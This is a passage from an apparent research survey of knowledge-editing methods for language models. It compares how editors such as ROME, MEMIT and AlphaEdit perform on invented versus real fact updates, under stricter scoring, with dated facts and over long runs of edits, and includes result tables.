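| None | 32.9 | 42.8 | 31.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.9 | 39.4 | 16.8 |
| ROME | 54.3 | over 100 | over 100 |
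| Definition in the prompt | 64.1 | 26.6 | 3.5 |
| Another entity's definition in the prompt | 26.5 | 56.3 | 37.1 |

Fine-tuning helped a lot when the answer was in the definition, but hardly at all on the full set of Wikipedia sentences. Putting the definition in the prompt reduced perplexity much more than fine-tuning did, so the definition was clearly useful. Onoe and colleagues treat ROME's results on Wikipedia sentences as outside its intended use, partly because definitions don't fit the format of its edits. That is a fair reason not to fault ROME, but the limitation matters because 40 percent of WikiFactDiff's updates are about new entities.

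Some of these entities were not new to the models. The test includes Brexit because the United Kingdom left the European Union in January 2020, but people had been writing about Brexit for years by then.

Later tests suggest learning about new entities is still difficult. *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (2025) tests LLaVA 1.5, a model that takes both text and images, on new entities of several kinds. After full fine-tuning, it answered 29 percent of the questions about companies correctly and 7 percent of those about cars. *KItCAT* (2026) includes documents about 24 fictitious companies. After ordinary training on them, Mistral 7B scored 13.6 percent, close to its 12.4 percent on obscure real subjects from Wikipedia. These scores give no sign that invented entities are easier or harder to learn about than real ones, though the two sets of documents differ in other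 ways. In ParallelEvents, where most of the main subjects are new, weight editors averaged about 6 percent.

A test can also use real facts that are almost certainly new to a model. *AutoDataBench* (2026) uses TALKIE, a 13-billion-parameter model whose main training text was all published before 1931. The test has 1,000 later facts, 100 from each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s, and also measures how well the model retains older knowledge. This avoids contamination without using invented facts, as long as TALKIE's later training to follow instructions didn't include the facts being tested.

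### Who was prime minister in 2021?

A new fact can mean that the old one has stopped being true or that it was never true. If a model gives the capital of Namibia as "Namibia", the edit to "Windhoek" corrects an answer that was never true. The Sunak edit only updates who holds the office now, because Boris Johnson is still the right answer to who was prime minister in 2021.

When an invented swap has no date, it is unclear when the new fact became true. If such an edit makes Justin Trudeau the British prime minister, the answer for 2021 could be Johnson or Trudeau, so a tester can't mark either one wrong.

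Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, built a benchmark called AToKe to test whether editors preserve superseded facts. They write each fact with a start and an end date, (s, r, o, t_s, t_u), and arrange the facts for one subject and relation in order. For the American presidency, this gives:

(Obama, 2009, 2017) → (Trump, 2017, 2021) → (Biden, 2021, …)

They collected 8,820 such chains from YAGO, a database that draws on Wikipedia, and started each one at the latest fact that GPT-J could recall. In one part of AToKe, the model gets a single edit, and in another it gets every edit in the chain, one after another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions that include dates. METO, their addition to existing editors, edits in the old fact along with the new one and trains the model to give the dates of each.

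| Editor | New fact, one edit | Old fact, one edit | Old facts, whole chain | Old fact, one edit, with METO | Old facts, whole chain, with METO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 80.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 30.1 | 21.8 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 15.9 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 30.3 | 21.9 |

Without METO, all three editors erased nearly all of the old answers, even though GPT-J had recalled the starting fact before the edit. METO recovered some of them, but it lowered MEMIT's score on the new fact after one edit from 99.7 to 86.4 percent.

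AToKe also tests edits that only extend a fact, such as telling the model that Biden was still president in 2023. ROME scored 99.9 percent on these, which isn't surprising because the answer stays the same.

CounterFact's usual scores would not detect the loss of old answers. Its specificity questions are about other subjects, and its efficacy score improves when an editor makes the old answer less likely.

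Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, explain why locate-and-edit methods lose the past. (This is not the Huang who led the work on HalluEditBench.) The key that these methods compute at the subject's name hardly depends on the date in the question. If k_new and k_old are the keys for two dates, a weight change ΔW satisfies

‖ΔW k_new − ΔW k_old‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖k_new − k_old‖

When the keys are nearly the same, the edit has nearly the same effect for both dates. If the date comes after the subject, the keys are identical, because these models compute each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it.

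The date does affect later layers, however, and PRISM Edit uses this. It searches for a single stored value that makes the model give the new answer when the question has a recent date or no date, and the old answer when it has an earlier date.

Real facts can also change back. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) tracks changes from January 2024 to October 2025, including changes in who is the world's richest person. In its data, the answer goes from Elon Musk to Bernard Arnault, Jeff Bezos, Arnault again and Musk again. Larry Ellison then holds the position for one day in September 2025 before it returns to Musk. "Musk" is therefore both an old answer and the current one, so an editor that suppressed old answers would also suppress the correct one.

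They tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about events before 2024 and on questions about single dated facts from 2024 and 2025.

| Method | Before 2024 | 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 11.3 |
| ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 |
| MEMIT | 25.2 | 8.0 |
| WISE | 46.9 | 11.1 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.1 | 71.2 |
| Simple retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 |
| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 |

Simple retrieval did as badly as ROME on the older questions, although it leaves the weights unchanged. It fetches only facts from 2024 and 2025, which probably distract the model from what it already knows. Chronos, the researchers' own method, also asks the model to recall earlier events and puts them on a timeline with the retrieved facts. Without that recall step, its score on the older questions with GPT-4o fell from 64.0 to 6.3 percent. In-context editing, like weight editing, therefore risks making the model fail on questions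 about the past, and tests with undated swaps can't detect this failure.

### Accepting the old answer and the new one

A model can also write the new answer while still accepting the old one as true. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then continued training on the same sentences with a different answer in each. The models stopped writing the old answer, but when asked whether it was correct, they often still agreed, and they agreed with the new answer too. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

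The training text never states that the old answer is wrong, and real updates usually don't either. A news report that Sunak has become prime minister may not mention Johnson. The update would fully pass a test that only checks what the model writes.

But accepting both answers is sometimes correct. A disease can have two cures, so learning about a second one shouldn't make a model reject the first. If only one person can hold an office at a time, accepting both names is an error unless the question includes a date. The new sentence alone often doesn't show whether a fact replaces the old one, so the model has to learn this from another source.

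Davidson and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 by asking whether a song had held a certain rank on the Billboard chart in a certain week. The models were worse at rejecting songs that had held that rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting other songs from the top ten. However, Gemini 3 Flash confused past and future weeks about equally, which looks more like a vague memory of dates than an old answer persisting after an update. GPT 5.4 confused past weeks more often, which fits their explanation better.

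Nguyen and colleagues found a related problem when they fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on MQuAKE. The new answer became likely, but the old one stayed likely as well. CoRSA therefore trains the model to increase the margin between them:

m = log P(new answer) − log P(old answer)

This makes sense for the question "Who is the prime minister?" But the training objective doesn't require the model to keep "Boris Johnson" as the answer for 2021, so a method could score well on it even if the edited model no longer gives that answer.

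Li and colleagues suggest giving the model a reason for the change. If a story explains that France dismantled the Eiffel Tower and sent it to Rome under a diplomatic agreement, the tower's years in Paris are in the past and no longer contradict the edit. When they made an unedited Qwen2.5 7B begin its answers with invented facts, it went on to contradict those facts in 95.6 percent of cases. With a story in the prompt, the rate fell to 6.6 percent.

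An unedited model that corrects a false statement is working properly, so the first figure doesn't prove that overwriting facts is inherently flawed, as they claim. The drop to 6.6 percent is more useful because it shows that an invented edit can represent a change over time if the tester supplies the events.

Their method, CODE, is meant to make this effect permanent. A copy of the model is given the story and generates answers, and the edited model is trained on the best of them. The edited model then generates its own answers without the story, and further training moves its word probabilities towards those of the copy. On MQuAKE's invented edits, CODE's models contradicted the new fact in 4.4 to 11.9 percent of cases, compared with up to 57.6 percent for AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning. None of the researchers' three main measures tests whether the model still places the tower in Paris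 at an earlier date.

### Invented facts with dates

Defenders of invented facts can reply that these are weaknesses of CounterFact, not of invented facts in general. A tester can make up a new company, a death or the date of a transfer as easily as a new location for the Louvre. Testers have already invented new entities, including Onoe and colleagues' made-up people and those in ParallelEvents.

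Researchers have also added dates to invented facts. To keep AToKe useful for newer models, Yin and colleagues ended each chain with an invented future fact, with dates as late as 2028. Huang and colleagues' TimeConflict contains 22,708 real changes from Wikidata in 24 relations. Each change has a fictional version that keeps the subject, old answer and dates but replaces the new answer with one drawn at random from the same relation.

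This is close to the matched experiment that would show whether falsehood itself affects knowledge editors. The table shows the percentage of dated questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly after 1,000 edits.

| Editor | New answer, real | New answer, invented | Old answer, real | Old answer, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 1.6 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 11.9 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 9.8 |
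| Fine-tuning | 12.8 | 9.0 | 11.4 | 13.2 |
| METO | 30.5 | 9.2 | 39.7 | 35.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 16.0 | 49.6 | 48.8 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 60.2 |

On new answers, the editors rank in the same order for real and invented changes. The rankings match better here than in most of the earlier comparisons, which supports the view that differences in relations and wording caused many of the reversals there.

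The gaps still changed a lot in size. AlphaEdit led METO by 13 points on real changes and 7 on invented ones. Nearly every editor did better on real changes, and contamination explains only part of that difference. Assuming that editing damaged no facts Llama already knew, AlphaEdit succeeded on about 38 percent of the real answers that Llama didn't know and 15 percent of the invented ones. Much of the remaining difference is probably because the invented answers were chosen at random, since someone's real next employer is usually a more likely guess than a random one.

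The three best editors preserved old answers about equally well in both versions, so an invented change can also test preservation, as long as it has a date. But Llama gave only 15.7 percent of the old answers before editing, and the researchers supplied the old fact in every condition except the unedited baseline. Much of the old-answer score must therefore come from teaching the model history it had never learned. To measure preservation, a tester would need to count only the old answers that the model already knew.

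Testers have done much less with invented changes that add an object or end a fact without replacing it, though both would be easy to write. If an invented transfer takes Ronaldo to a new club, the model should still list Portugal among his teams. If the invented change is that he retires, the model should stop naming a current club but still name the right one for 2022. Vietnam's abolished districts are a real example of facts ending without a replacement, but Phan and Nguyen didn't test editing methods on them.

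## How much of the gap comes from scoring, source text and scale?

Editors that score above 95 percent on CounterFact often do much worse in conditions close to normal use. Supporters of testing with real updates tend to blame the invented facts, but CounterFact also differs from normal use in how testers score the answers, what form the new fact comes in, and how many edits one model receives. If these differences cause most of the gap, replacing invented facts, such as the Louvre edit, with real ones, such as the Sunak edit, would do little to close it.

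The problems with scoring, source text and scale would all remain if every invented fact in a test were replaced with a real one. Scoring and scale lower editors' results about as much on true facts as on false ones. Source text may lower them more on real updates, though probably because of how the texts are written.

### QAEdit and the WILD procedure

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built a test set called QAEdit from 19,249 questions already used to test language models. Some are questions people typed into Google, and others come from trivia websites or OpenAI's SimpleQA. One asks who the photographer Grete Stern was married to (Horacio Coppola). GPT-4 picked out each question's subject, which editors like ROME need, and wrote a reworded version of the question. The answers are true, and the researchers edited the model only on questions it had got wrong,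 so QAEdit tests corrections more than updates.

In the QAEdit test, each edit changed one fact in a fresh copy of Llama 2 7B, and the model then answered freely. FT-M succeeded on 61.1 percent of the edits, ROME on 58.5, MEMIT on 55.2, MEND on 33.3, WISE on 21.6 and GRACE on 1.2. The average was 38.5 percent, compared with 96.8 percent in earlier reports. Under the usual scoring, the same six editors also average 96.8 percent on the same edits, so the choice of facts can't explain any of the difference.

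Their procedure, called WILD ("Without Intervention, Live Decoding"), changes the usual tests in four ways. It puts a short instruction before the question, whereas the usual tests repeat the exact wording of the edit. The model continues from its own words instead of the correct ones. It stops at a full stop, a line break or an end marker, instead of at the length of the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini judges the whole answer, so a partial match earns no marks.

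The researchers applied both kinds of scoring to the same edits on three test sets. These are average success rates, in percent, over three models:

| Test set | New answers | Usual scoring | WILD |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Invented | 95.6 | 43.8 |
| CounterFact | Invented | 96.5 | 55.7 |
| QAEdit | True | 95.6 | 38.9 |

Switching from the usual scoring to WILD lowers scores by 41 to 57 points. Under WILD, QAEdit is only 5 points below zsRE and 17 below CounterFact, and its more varied questions could explain these differences. They don't appear under the usual scoring, where all the sets score within a point of each other.

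### Teacher forcing with a three-word answer

Suppose an edit is meant to teach a model that Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in physics, but the model would still answer "Albert Einstein". The table uses made-up model choices to show how teacher forcing would score the edit, treating each word as one token.

| Text the tester gives the model | Model's top choice | Correct word | Mark |
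|---|---|---|---|
| Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics? | Albert | Wilhelm | 0 |
| The question, then "Wilhelm" | Conrad | Conrad | 1 |
| The question, then "Wilhelm Conrad" | Röntgen | Röntgen | 1 |

When the model wrongly produces "Albert", the tester replaces it with "Wilhelm", which leaks part of the answer and makes the rest of the name easy to guess. The edit therefore scores 67 percent, although the model would have named the wrong man without this help.

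Teacher forcing also reveals the length of the expected answer, because scoring stops after three words. Yang, Sun and colleagues report that the edited model answered this question with Röntgen's full name and then kept repeating it. For another question, about when April Fools' Day ends at noon, the model began with the expected answer, "April 1st", but then said that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Both answers look completely correct if the tester cuts them off at the expected length.

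WILD is arguably too strict about the first example. The judge's instructions count a repeated answer as wrong, but a reader would still learn who won the prize. Part of the drop under WILD therefore comes from models that learned the fact but didn't stop generating text.

The researchers also changed the scoring step by step, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

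| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Judge marks the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

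Letting the model decide when to stop caused the largest drop for every editor except GRACE. GRACE lost most of its score when the instruction was added, probably because it uses a stored edit only when the question closely resembles that edit.

The choice of scoring can also change which editor looks best. Pohl and colleagues found that MEMIT came first on CounterFact by one method and last by another. They also checked automatic graders against people's ratings of 200 answers. Qwen2.5 32B was right about 90 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the test set, which was slightly better overall than searching the text for the expected answer. The smaller Mistral 7B was right only 63 to 76 percent of the time, so a procedure like WILD needs a good grader.

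### Edits that ignore the word "not"

Even an editor that passes a strict test may have taught the model something cruder than the fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues suspect in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) that many edits are shortcuts that tie a name to a word. One CounterFact edit changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The researchers then asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the model had learned the fact, it shouldn't answer "English".

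The researchers tested nine locate-and-edit methods, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. After AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer to 95.6 percent of the ordinary CounterFact prompts and 73.1 percent of the negated ones. On zsRE the figures were 94.2 and 87.5 percent. When the researchers instead used the negated sentence for the edit, which should have taught the model that Darrieux's language was *not* English, it still gave the new answer to 83.0 percent of the ordinary CounterFact prompts.

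This is unsurprising given how these editors work. Like a date that follows the subject's name, the word "not" comes too late to change the key, so only later steps in the model can take the negation into account. The same would be true of a real update.

Liu, Xu and colleagues describe a complete failure on all four of their test sets, but on Wiki-Counterfact, Llama gave the new answer to only 4 to 8 percent of the negated prompts. The main results also don't include an unedited model. Language models may handle negated prompts badly even before editing, so it's hard to know how much of the problem comes from editing.

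In a second test, the edited model had to label a statement of the new fact as true or false. After MEMIT's CounterFact edits, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer 93.4 percent of the time but labeled the statement true only 37.3 percent of the time. Some of this drop could come from the new facts being false. Darrieux's native language was French, and a model trained on plenty of evidence for this could reject a statement that it was another language. Repeating the test with real updates would show how much of the drop comes from shortcuts.

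### Triples, running text and extracted triples

News of a change normally arrives as an article rather than a triple, so *AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave editing methods each update in three forms: a triple, running text, and a list of triples that ChatGPT extracted from the text.

Their real updates form a new set called WikiUpdate. Unlike most sets of real changes, it comes from a single copy of Wikidata, dated September 2023, and relies on its recorded start and end dates. For each subject and relation, the researchers compared the most recent object with the one that applied just before April 2021. For the British head of government, these are Rishi Sunak (from 25 October 2022) and Boris Johnson (from 24 July 2019). The text comes from the opening paragraphs of the Wikipedia articles on the subject and the object. The researchers used ChatGPT and their own checks to remove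 texts that didn't contain the update.

No such articles exist for invented facts, so ChatGPT wrote a paragraph in the style of Wikipedia for each one. One invented fact was that the truck maker Iveco produced the iPhone 5. ChatGPT sometimes refused to write about facts that were too obviously wrong, such as the United Kingdom being in Asia.

The table shows the percentage of successful edits on GPT-J, with invented facts from CounterFact and real ones from WikiUpdate. ROME and MEMIT can't work from running text.

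| Method | Invented, triple | Invented, text | Invented, extracted | Real, triple | Real, text | Real, extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.6 | – | 16.7 | 99.6 | – | 2.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | – | 16.3 | 99.8 | – | 2.3 |
| LoRA | 86.0 | 17.9 | 21.2 | 91.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 98.7 | 2.7 | 21.0 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| In-context editing (IKE) | 89.6 | 74.2 | 47.1 | 99.1 | 76.1 | 29.4 |

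ROME scored equally well on invented and real triples, but with extracted triples its score fell by 83 points on the invented facts and 97 on the real ones. The form of the update affected ROME's score much more than whether the fact was real.

Success rates on invented and real triples aren't always similar. With Mistral 7B, ROME succeeded on 76 percent of the CounterFact triples and 24 percent of the real ones, while MEMIT succeeded on 80 and 56 percent. Rates for the invented edits in MQuAKE were in between, at 61 percent for ROME and 64 percent for MEMIT, so the type of fact probably explains some of the difference.

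It's also unclear why real updates did worse than invented ones after extraction. Wu and colleagues point out that the Wikipedia texts are longer and produce more triples per edit. They also suggest that in-context methods may work better with text written by a language model.

The direction of the triples is probably another reason. ChatGPT's triples from the paragraph about Sunak all have him as their subject, such as (Rishi Sunak, has served as, Prime Minister of the United Kingdom). ROME would attach this fact to Sunak's name, so the edit is unlikely to help the model answer the test question, which asks who leads the United Kingdom and mentions only the country. A paragraph that ChatGPT writes about the iPhone 5 is more likely to keep the phone as the subject.

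The researchers examined 100 CounterFact edits that MEMIT failed to make from extracted triples. Poor extraction caused only 22 of the failures, where the triples were incomplete or ambiguous. In another 59, the edited model gave an irrelevant answer, and in the other 19 it gave the old one. MEMIT seems to have trouble making several related edits at once.

A tester could separate the effect of truth from that of writing style by having ChatGPT write the same kind of paragraph for both real and invented facts. Running text isn't necessarily an obstacle, since background stories helped with every training method Gao and colleagues tried. But they trained the model on questions and answers based on the stories, whereas the LoRA method in AKEW trained on the text itself.

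### Half a million questions from Wikidata

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) created WikiBigEdit to test editors on far more real facts than earlier datasets contain. They compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024, covering eight intervals of ten days to a month. For each interval, a program lists the new or changed triples and removes unsuitable ones, such as those with names longer than five words or with several objects for the same subject and relation. It then pairs each remaining fact with a similar one that should stay the same.

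The program also looks for pairs of changed facts that form a chain. For example, the podcast is named after the iPod, and Apple makes the iPod, so a two-hop question can ask which company makes the product that podcasts are named after. Only about 3.9 percent of the changes can be combined this way. Language models turn the triples into questions, then reword the questions and rewrite them in the voice of characters such as a detective or a pirate. A final check removes questions that give away the answer. The result is 506,035 question-answer pairs, with 26,790 to 121,754 in each interval.

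Many of these facts are old. One question is who supervised the doctoral studies of Omar Khayyám, a Persian mathematician and poet who died in the twelfth century. Someone presumably added the answer to Wikidata in 2024. Only 10,409 of the pairs have a date, and some of those describe much older events. WikiBigEdit is therefore better described as a test of adding a very large number of true facts than of keeping up with events.

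### Retrieval and continued fine-tuning

Thede and colleagues compared editors with two more general ways of updating a model. The first, retrieval, stores every question and answer in a searchable memory and puts the two closest matches in the prompt. The second continues training the model with LoRA on each interval's questions.

On Llama 2 7B, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy fell steadily to that of the unedited model within 10,000 edits. Across five models and all eight intervals, retrieval got nearly three times as many of the edited questions right as the editors did, partly because its memory contains the exact test questions. But it also correctly answered 78.6 percent of the reworded questions and 66.2 percent of those in a character's voice. It took at most twice as long to answer.

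Retrieval hardly helped with multi-hop questions. It found both necessary facts only 10 percent of the time, probably because the link between them, such as the iPod, doesn't appear in the question. Even when it found both, the models often failed to combine them. Retrieval's accuracy on reworded questions from earlier intervals also fell as the memory filled up.

LoRA fine-tuning worked well for about the first 100,000 questions, then its accuracy fell to that of the unedited model or lower. Merging blends each interval's newly trained weights into the earlier ones with a weight of 0.25. It started out behind ordinary LoRA but overtook it after about 100,000 questions and kept working to the end.

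Fine-tuning had an advantage in this comparison because it went through each interval's questions ten times. MEMIT's results also depend on batch size. In Yang, Sun and colleagues' experiments, it did best when it made all 1,000 edits at once, but its success rate was still below 30 percent.

### How many edits can a model take?

Yang, Sun and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another to the same model and scored the results with WILD. On QAEdit, ROME, MEMIT and MEND succeeded on almost none, GRACE on about 2 percent and WISE on 6 to 20 percent, depending on the model. FT-M averaged 40.5 percent, but it badly damaged the models' other knowledge. The average for all the editors was 9.3 percent. (The paper describes this as the average without FT-M, but its detailed results show that FT-M is included. Without it, the average is about 3 percent.)

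The same calculation gives 8.2 percent for zsRE and 10.9 percent for CounterFact. The result for QAEdit, which uses true answers, falls between those for the two invented sets, so these editors would almost certainly still collapse if testers replaced every invented fact with a real one.

How much this matters depends on how many edits a model needs. Excluding population figures, WikiFactDiff had roughly 340 replacements a month, so 1,000 edits would cover about three months. Covering every change in Wikidata would take 1,000 edits within a few hours.

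Several editors from 2026 keep working through many more edits. Liu, Zhu and colleagues, who developed NAS, define the collapse point as the first check at which an overall CounterFact score falls to 60 or below. On Llama 3 8B, NAS raised MEMIT's collapse point from 400 to 1,500 edits. AlphaEdit collapsed at 4,000 edits without NAS, but with NAS it did not collapse during the test of 20,877 edits.

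Their explanation of the collapse, that growing weights and growing value vectors feed each other, doesn't depend on whether the facts are true. In the simplest form of a ROME-style edit, the size of the weight matrix changes as follows:

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The matrix grows whenever the new value vector is longer than the old one. False facts might make the collapse happen sooner if they need longer vectors to override what the model has learned, but true facts wouldn't prevent it.

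These results use the older kinds of scoring, however. CounterFact compares probabilities, so a ruined model can still score about 50 percent by chance. After the full run on Llama 3, MEMIT scored 51 percent on efficacy, 51 on generalization and 49 on specificity. On zsRE, where the expected answer has to be the model's top choice, it scored less than 1 percent on all three. AlphaEdit with NAS avoided this collapse, reaching 98 percent efficacy on CounterFact and also doing well on zsRE. But scores like these often fell by half under WILD, even after a single edit.

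Other evidence on long runs is mixed. *HiEdit* (2026), which chooses different layers for different facts, gives examples of early and recent zsRE edits that survive 20,000 edits. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) reports a negligible drop up to 5,000 edits with a method that selects relevant edits and adjusts the model's output. But *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports a larger drop when testing whether edited models can still use new facts while following instructions. Its own method's score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3 percent after 20 edits to 59.2 percent after 40.

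Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, explain why UltraEdit and RLEdit hold up better than most. Both keep a running average and spread of the vectors they use to compute edits, and rescale each new vector to match:

z̃ = (z − m) / σ

Here z combines the model's internal state with the gradient for the edit, m is the running mean, and σ is the running standard deviation. Both editors collapsed without this step. When it was included, earlier edits made later ones more successful because they improved the estimates of m and σ.

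The proof assumes that edits are random draws from the same distribution. A shuffled list of invented facts fits that assumption well. Real changes may not fit it, because an election can replace dozens of officeholders in a week and a football transfer window can move hundreds of players in a month. This is a reason to test long runs of real changes in the order they happened, although a tester could also arrange invented edits in similar bursts.
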